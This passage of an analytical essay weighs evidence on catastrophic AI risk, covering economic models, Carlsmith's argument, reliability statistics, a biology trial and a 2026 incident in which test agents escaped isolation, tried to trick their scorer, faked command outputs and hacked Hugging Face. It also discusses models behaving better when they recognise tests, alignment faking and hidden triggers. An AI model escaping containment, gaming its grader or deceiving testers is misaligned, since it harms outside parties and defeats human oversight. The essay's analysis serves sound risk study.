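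As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them than more consumption, so at some point they should stop. That point depends on their risk aversion, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, $v$ rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before $v$ reaches 10. If $\gamma$ is 2, $v$ equals $7c-1$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today, and a rise of 57% is enough. With a 1% hazard, Jones gets these results:

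| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones says that his hazards of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". His other model does without them. Society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking by comparing total welfare $U$ with and without the technology:

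$$x^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{no AI}}}{U_{\text{AI}}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 2 and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the limit is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because more wealth does little for people who are already rich. Longer lives make up for a risk of death far better than more consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average, the limit for 10% growth would be 29%.

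These numbers are limits on the risk people should accept, and they would be the same whether the true risk was 0.001% or 50%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people would disagree, and he notes that they might want a lower limit.

### A formula that fits every opinion

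Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to what Cowen asked for, because they set out the steps by which AI could end the world:

$$P(\text{doom}) = p_1\,p_2\left[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that, within a chosen period, AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than humans. If it does, $p_2$ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, $p_3$ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't conflict at first, $p_4$ is the chance that something goes wrong later and the AI resists correction. "Doom" covers extinction and permanent loss of human control.

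Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. They therefore chose values that roughly reproduce the overall risk that various people have stated, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Four of their nine examples are:

| Overall risk to reproduce | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |
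| Yoshua Bengio, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Dario Amodei, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% |

The formula can show what people disagree about, but not which of these totals is right, because it can produce any of them. Although the values for Bengio and Amodei give almost the same total, one set gives such AI an even chance of arriving, while the other treats its arrival as certain and assumes that humans will probably stay in charge.

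Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, calculate how much risk is worth taking, but their limits are far lower. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, Jones's limit is 4.9% and theirs is below 0.001%.

The difference comes almost entirely from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be barely worth living. With risk aversion of 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or almost $2 billion for someone who consumes $40,000. Jones's multiple of 6 is based on estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, so his limit is more believable. In both models, people with ordinary risk aversion should refuse a one-in-ten gamble if the reward is only faster growth.

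Growiec and Prettner (2025) add in a later preprint, *The Paradox of Doom*, that people who take extinction seriously have less incentive to prevent it. Their reasoning resembles the interest-rate argument, which also takes the risk as given.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability itself is a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

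| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
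| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This is a model in that a sceptic can inspect its assumptions, but the inputs are one person's judgments. For example, Carlsmith chose 40% for the third step partly because he thought developers might remove most of the danger by training systems not to seek power in situations where people could observe it. He also thought a system might pretend to be safer than it was, but neither consideration implies a particular number.

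Splitting a claim into steps can also bias the estimate. If people are reluctant to go above 80% for any step, they can't get more than 26% from six steps or 11% from ten, however strong the case is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses it and tries a version with fewer steps. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his steps were false, which makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound.

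He also has doubts in the other direction, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report. The reviewers' own estimates of the risk ranged from less than one in a million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than three in four (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Careful readers of the same argument differed by a factor of more than 500,000, so the argument has done little to establish how large the risk is. A shorter version of the report, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, later appeared in an Oxford University Press collection that Thorstad co-edited.

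### What the published sceptics have shown

Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in 2024 in the peer-reviewed journal Philosophical Studies, criticises the idea that AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than any human. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the rest, and that physical limits constrain computing. Even if computing power grew exponentially, intelligence might grow much more slowly. He concludes that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported.

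This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence. It is less of a problem for Carlsmith, who relies less on such a leap and allows that many systems could gain power gradually.

Thorstad has also criticised mathematical results on power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best for its goal, there is a 75% chance that its best strategy is to stay on.

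The mathematics in this example does not account for training. Developers train AI to have particular goals, and they might succeed in making it prefer to shut down when asked. An AI that prefers to stay on may also have no desire to disempower humanity, or no ability to do so. Thorstad's working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and fail to establish the kind of power-seeking that the argument for catastrophe requires. Growiec and Prettner cite Turner's work as a reason to expect AI to seek power, so this criticism also applies to part of their case.

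If Thorstad is right about all of this, some leading arguments for a high risk fail. That should lower the estimates of people who relied on those arguments, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Nobody has published a tested model in which superhuman AI is safe either, so a sceptic who wants to estimate the risk has to rely on judgment, as Carlsmith did.

### Reviews and experiments

Several reviews have assessed the arguments. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey in the peer-reviewed journal Philosophy Compass, covers power-seeking and rapid self-improvement, along with objections to both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a preprint organised around claims close to Carlsmith's premises, judges the evidence concerning but inconclusive. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals but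 no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes. Three years later, a review of experiments would need to cover much more.

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors warned in Science in May 2024 that companies and governments were unprepared for extreme risks from AI, including a loss of human control. Science published the article as a Policy Forum, a format for arguments about policy. It contains no new experiment or estimate of the risk, though it is sometimes cited as the peer-reviewed case for concern. Bengio also chaired the 2026 International AI Safety Report, for which more than 100 experts, backed by some 30 countries, reviewed the evidence. The report is closer to the assessments governments commission on climate change, but it describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is.

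Experimental research has grown faster than theory. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research reported that a Claude model sometimes behaved strategically to protect its values from retraining. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, and Nature published their results in January 2026. Much of the testing on the newest models appears only in the reports companies publish at release.

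| Kind | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Jones, growth and extinction | Peer-reviewed, 2024 |
| Formal model | Growiec and Prettner, formula for doom | Peer-reviewed, 2026 |
| Formal model | Growiec and Prettner, incentives to prevent extinction | Preprint |
| Formal model | Turner and colleagues, power-seeking | Peer-reviewed conference, 2021 |
| Argument | Carlsmith, six steps | Grant-maker's report, then book chapter |
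| Argument | Thorstad, self-improvement | Peer-reviewed, 2024 |
| Argument | Thorstad, power-seeking | Working paper |
| Argument | Bengio and colleagues in Science | Policy article in a journal |
| Review | Bales and colleagues | Peer-reviewed, 2024 |
| Review | *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | Preprint |
| Review | International AI Safety Report | Report for governments |
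| Experiment | Greenblatt and colleagues | Preprint, partly by company staff |
| Experiment | Betley and colleagues | Peer-reviewed, 2026 |
| Experiment | Tests in model release documents | Company reports |

The list isn't complete, but it shows why the answer to Cowen depends on what he wants. There are peer-reviewed models, arguments and experiments, but nobody has checked a peer-reviewed estimate of the risk against outcomes.

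### How many papers a real danger would produce

Some studies would be missing however dangerous AI was. To test an estimate of extinction risk against data, researchers would need a record of civilisations that built advanced AI and whether each survived. They couldn't have that record whether the risk was 50% or 0.01%, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind about the risk.

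The small number of formal models is barely more informative. An economist can write a model like Jones's whatever the true risk, so the number of models mostly depends on how many economists find the subject interesting and think they can publish on it. Experiments can reveal more, because they test whether AI systems have the tendencies predicted in the arguments.

For the literature as a whole, suppose there was a 40% chance that a large body of reviewed work would exist by now if the risk were substantial, and a 20% chance if it weren't. The 20% is higher than the false-alarm rate used earlier for silence in general, because scholars often write at length about dangers that turn out to be small. The lack of a large literature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and lowers a 10% probability of substantial risk to 7.7%. For a much larger reduction, Cowen would have to argue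 that a substantial risk would almost certainly have produced a large reviewed literature by now.

### What journals check and reward

Peer reviewers mainly check whether a paper is new, whether its methods are sound and whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions. They can't confirm that a made-up hazard is correct. Jones's paper and Growiec and Prettner's both passed peer review, although their limits on acceptable risk differ by a factor of several thousand.

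Reviewers also miss simpler problems. For example, Growiec and Prettner's table gives the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction as 0.0028, or 0.28%. But the text of their April 2026 manuscript, in which they thank two reviewers, says 0.0028%, which is a hundred times too low.

The two economists say that seven journals rejected their paper without sending it to reviewers, including one devoted to studying the future, which said that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal sent it to reviewers, who complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support, and then rejected it. Economic Modelling published it in 2026, according to Growiec's website.

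The reviewers' objection was reasonable, since the probabilities are guesses. But if journals reject theoretical work on extinction because it lacks data that only an extinction could provide, the shortage of published work partly reflects the journals' standards. Under Cowen's test, the same missing data then counts twice, first when a journal rejects a paper and again when a critic points out that none has been published.

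Growiec says that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors are cautious, while small changes to established models are much easier to publish. He is not a neutral judge of why journals rejected his own work, and some of the rejections may have been deserved. Journals have also published some work on the subject. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) had already appeared in a journal, and *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) was published in American Economic Review: Insights about a year after the working paper. Jones was already one of the best-known economists working on growth, which probably helped.

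A year is quick for publishing in economics but slow for AI. Growiec and Prettner first posted their paper in March 2025 and released the files for reproducing the published results 14 months later. At the rate that Andrews and Farboodi counted for 2025, leading companies would release about 19 major models in that time. The delay hardly matters for a formula, which doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, but readers of an experiment will want to know whether the result still holds for systems several generations newer. Machine-learning researchers partly avoid the problem by posting preprints first and publishing at conferences, which usually accept or reject papers within months.

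Faster peer review wouldn't fill the gaps left by research that outsiders can't do. The companies that build the strongest models decide who can study them before release, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 before its release, which was enough time to run some tests but not to complete a study for a journal. Companies also have reasons to keep results private, such as protecting trade secrets or preventing misuse. If the best evidence of danger or safety is inside these companies, a search of academic journals won't find it.

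Career incentives can distort the literature in either direction. A young economist who spends two years on human extinction may have nothing to show a hiring committee, and an employee whose wealth is in AI shares has a reason not to alarm investors. But charitable funders pay people to study AI risk, and a frightening result gets more attention than a dull one. Carlsmith chose to work for such a funder and to write his report, and he admits that this puts him in a group selected for concern. It is hard to say which pressures are stronger, but those against publishing probably suppress formal work in economics more than warnings in general, which have always been common.

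### What climate science had before it had a literature

Cowen's comparison with climate change is fair for 2023, when climate scientists had thousands of papers and decades of measurements. It looks different if we use the climate research that existed when climate change was already a danger but few people were studying it.

John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C, roughly twice today's best estimate. Guy Callendar used weather records in 1938 to argue that warming had already begun, but most meteorologists were unconvinced. Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii started in 1958, but governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988. Thomas Peterson and colleagues searched for papers from 1965 to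 1979 relevant to the direction of future climate change and found just 71, of which 44 predicted warming and seven predicted cooling.

Few scientists had published on global warming by 1938, and the literature stayed thin for another 40 years, even though the basic theory was correct and studying the subject put careers at less risk than studying human extinction might. Dismissing global warming for that reason would have been a mistake. So it is not unusual for a real danger to be discussed for 20 years without producing a large literature.

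But Callendar could draw on Tyndall's laboratory result, which anyone could repeat, and Arrhenius's theory, which predicted a temperature that thermometers could eventually check. People who worry about AI still lack an equivalent. Carlsmith's six steps and Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities don't predict a quantity that rises a little each year and that researchers could measure to test them. If researchers found such a quantity, they could start testing the theory long before a catastrophe, and a lack of published results would be much better evidence that the danger was small.

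## What tests and incidents can show about a disaster that has not happened

AI developers and outside researchers test AI systems directly, and their results are the closest equivalent so far to the measurements that climate scientists had. A test that finds nothing wrong is an absence of warning, like a quiet market or a missing study. How much it shows depends on how many times the testers looked and how closely their tests resembled real use.

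### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers run an AI system $n$ times and it never fails. If $p$ is the true failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

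| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Ten thousand clean runs may sound like plenty, but a billion runs is not a large number for a popular chatbot.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against the opposite mistake of treating zero events as proof of safety. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

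Engineers faced this problem with safety-critical software long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

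In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could confirm such a figure by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the average wait for a failure to 114 years. By the rule of three, testers would have to run them for three times that long without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is that low.

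Littlewood and Strigini also asked what to expect from a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, if we know nothing else about it. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only 50%, and the chance that it will run another 10,000 is 9%. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but very little of that confidence comes from the test.

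A developer's record with earlier products is also limited evidence. If a method of building software has succeeded all $n$ times it was used, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By that formula, if a company had released ten safe AI models, the next would still have a one-in-twelve chance of being unsafe. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which favors the developer when each model can do things the last one couldn't.

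Several safeguards together may protect people less than their separate failure rates suggest. Butler and Finelli consider a system in which three versions of a program vote on each answer, so it fails only if at least two are wrong. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI company that uses one model to monitor another faces the same problem. If the first model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs and the monitor independently misses one bad action in 1,000, there will be about one undetected failure in a million runs. If the monitor tends to fail in the same situations as the model, the rate could be as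 high as one in 1,000.

### When the test differs from real use

These calculations assume that testers draw their cases from the same range of situations that will arise in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Engineers can compensate for short tests of a bridge by loading it with far more than its normal traffic. Software has no clear equivalent, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under heavy stress.

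AI systems create a further difficulty if they can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $d$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about its behaviour in use, so the bound becomes:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-d)}$$

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the results limit its failure rate to 0.03%. If it recognised 95% of them as tests, only the other 500 show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested, and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognised all of them, the results set no limit on its failure rate outside testing.

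A test can also exaggerate the danger. To find out what a model can do, developers sometimes switch off safeguards or set tasks that may be impossible. Bad behaviour seen under those conditions might be rare in ordinary use.

### A null result in a biology laboratory

One fear about AI is that it could help people without scientific training make biological weapons. In the largest public trial on this question, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know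 which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. A panel of experts and superforecasters expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A null result was therefore 64% likely if AI had this effect and about 95% likely if it had none. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which is only mild evidence against a doubling.

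The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 86% chance that AI helped at least somewhat.

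The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as a tenfold increase in what novices could achieve with these models. This matters because the models had done very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, and some people had taken those scores as a sign of what novices could do. In the trial, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

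The results are reassuring only about models available in mid-2025, which were already several months old when the results came out in February 2026. They also don't extend to experts, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes, or to novices with more practice at using AI. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, so even a success would not have shown that they could make a weapon alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

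### Training that made a model malicious

A positive test result has an advantage over a negative one, because a single well-controlled case can show that a kind of behaviour is possible. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI.

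The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The retrained model gave malicious or harmful answers 20% of the time. In some, it recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

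In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends more on the intention the training examples imply than on the code itself. They found a similar effect after training on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

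The retrained model's 20% figure is not an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave in use, because the researchers chose the questions and deliberately trained the model on bad examples. They also describe the behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerns AI that plans to gain power. They say their tests may not predict whether a model could do practical harm. Other researchers found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the effect, and that a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it.

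The experiment is more worrying as evidence about testing. A tester who examined GPT-4o beforehand would have recorded a perfect score on these questions, and a developer might then have retrained it for a narrow purpose without expecting its answers on other subjects to change. In another version, the model gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger. Testers who didn't know the trigger could have run many tests and found nothing. The result also surprised the researchers, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can yet list all the tendencies worth testing for.

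### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks on a computer) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked another company. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability, and OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had given this model fewer safeguards than its public products to see the full extent of the model's abilities.

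The agents got around the isolation and set up a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems. Many of them were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents began looking for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they gained control of servers and obtained limited private data.

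OpenAI allowed outsiders to study what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at its offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary post of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The aim stated most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results of computer commands, though the ones the investigators saw were easily recognisable as trials. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

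The attack didn't advance even the agents' own goal. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would reject it without a genuine solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for one.

### What the incident supports

The incident shows that a mechanism in the argument for catastrophic risk can occur outside a thought experiment. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to gain access to anything beyond their task. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the whole group. This resembles the power-seeking that Turner's theorems and Carlsmith's report lead people to expect. In 2023, the review of evidence for existential risk found no public example of AI seeking power against its developers' wishes. The Hugging Face incident can reasonably be counted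 as one, although the agents sought access in order to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to keep it.

The incident also shows that safeguards failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. Agents first used a message board in May, and one OpenAI team noticed it later that month. But the people who dealt with a related system failure in early July didn't know how significant the board was. Their repairs wiped it, but agents had rebuilt it by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished restoring the system.

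Neither finding gives a probability of catastrophe. The incident's figure of 700 agents out of 1,200, or 58%, does not show how often AI agents in general would join an attack, because it comes mainly from one experimental model on one unusually hard test. The agents were also reading each other's messages, so their decisions were far from independent, and the incident is statistically closer to one event than to 700. Nobody has published how many comparable tests passed without trouble.

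Even a reliable rate of such incidents would be only part of the calculation. A rough way to write the annual chance of catastrophe by this route is:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \approx \text{incidents per year} \times P(\text{an incident becomes a catastrophe})$$

When the annual risk of catastrophe is small, it roughly equals the number of incidents per year multiplied by the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. Ten incidents a year would imply a 1% annual risk if that chance were one in 1,000, and a 0.001% risk if it were one in a million. The Hugging Face incident provides evidence about how often incidents happen but little about how likely one is to become a catastrophe, because it did not test most of the difficult steps between stealing a company's data and disempowering humanity.

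The incident should still change people's estimates somewhat. Suppose there was a 60% chance of seeing an event like this by now if the risk is substantial, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a person who was 10% confident that the risk is substantial should become 18% confident. Someone who thinks capable agents with weakened safeguards would cause such trouble whether or not the risk is substantial should choose closer percentages and update less. Someone who had expected current AI to be unable to carry out an unplanned attack has more reason to reconsider.

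### Whether containment is reassuring

A sceptic can point out that people contained the damage and then repaired the weaknesses. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

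The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has since quarantined the model, delayed some training and begun to strengthen its monitoring and test isolation. On this reading, AI is following the path of other technologies that became safer because engineers studied their failures. If small failures keep coming before large ones, developers will have many chances to learn.

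This is a reasonable argument against treating the incident as a near miss with extinction, but a weaker argument that the next failure will also be small. The agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the first repair in July didn't keep them out. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a repair can introduce new faults, and that the only way to be confident in it is to run the system for a long time afterwards without a failure. They also found that debugging tends to remove the most frequent faults first, so the ones that remain can be rare and hard to find. OpenAI's repairs are recent, and outsiders haven't checked whether they work. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's plan for fixing them.

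Some people closest to the incident were much more pessimistic about it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, used the same phrase and thought it might be the last such warning. That fear depends on future AI being much better at avoiding detection, and an incident full of clumsy and pointless hacking can't establish that it will be.

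A longer record of contained incidents would support the sceptic, but only slowly. Even if people had contained ten out of ten similar incidents, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next would escape control would still be 26%. The bound also assumes that later incidents involve similar systems. If AI becomes more capable between incidents, the early ones are a poor guide to whether people could contain a later one.

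Investigating incidents in detail could reveal more than counting them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it, find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and check that the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but its own staff had six days at OpenAI.

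## How other untested hazards were judged

Scientists have several times had to decide whether to risk a disaster that had never happened. They feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, that a particle collider might destroy the Earth and that altered bacteria might start an epidemic. They had no past cases from which to estimate the risk, so they had to find other evidence.

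### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could make the surrounding air fuse too, until the reaction spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance.

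To find out whether the reaction could spread, physicists compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found losses would exceed gains. The margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, but reaching them would have required much bigger bombs than anyone was then planning.

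In the 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", three physicists allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analyzed, and they called for further work. By then, the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. The people who judged the danger during the war were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work.

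In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report that would produce this figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. The argument against ignition was sound, but the best-known estimate of the risk was probably worthless. In 1979, two physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and 20 times the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) that the oceans contain.

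### What cosmic rays show about colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek added to public alarm by mentioning strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter, though he called a disaster "not plausible". Wilczek then joined three other physicists in reviewing the danger.

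In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways a particle collision might cause a catastrophe. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet that converted all the matter around it into more of itself. The strangelet disaster requires several unlikely conditions, including that small strangelets survive long enough and carry a negative charge. The four physicists thought that established theory excluded all three disasters and saw no reason to delay starting the collider.

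They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed many objects that astronomers can still see.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compared cosmic-ray collisions with those planned at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. They expected about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. Cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ times a second, which adds up to more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ collisions over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years. Cosmic rays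 have therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, whose surface is 10,000 times larger.

By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless runs would limit the risk from the LHC to about 3 in 100,000, and the Sun's billion harmless runs would limit it to 3 in a billion. But these limits hold only if cosmic-ray collisions are equivalent to those in a collider, and the speed of their products can differ. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on, so anything they create can be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

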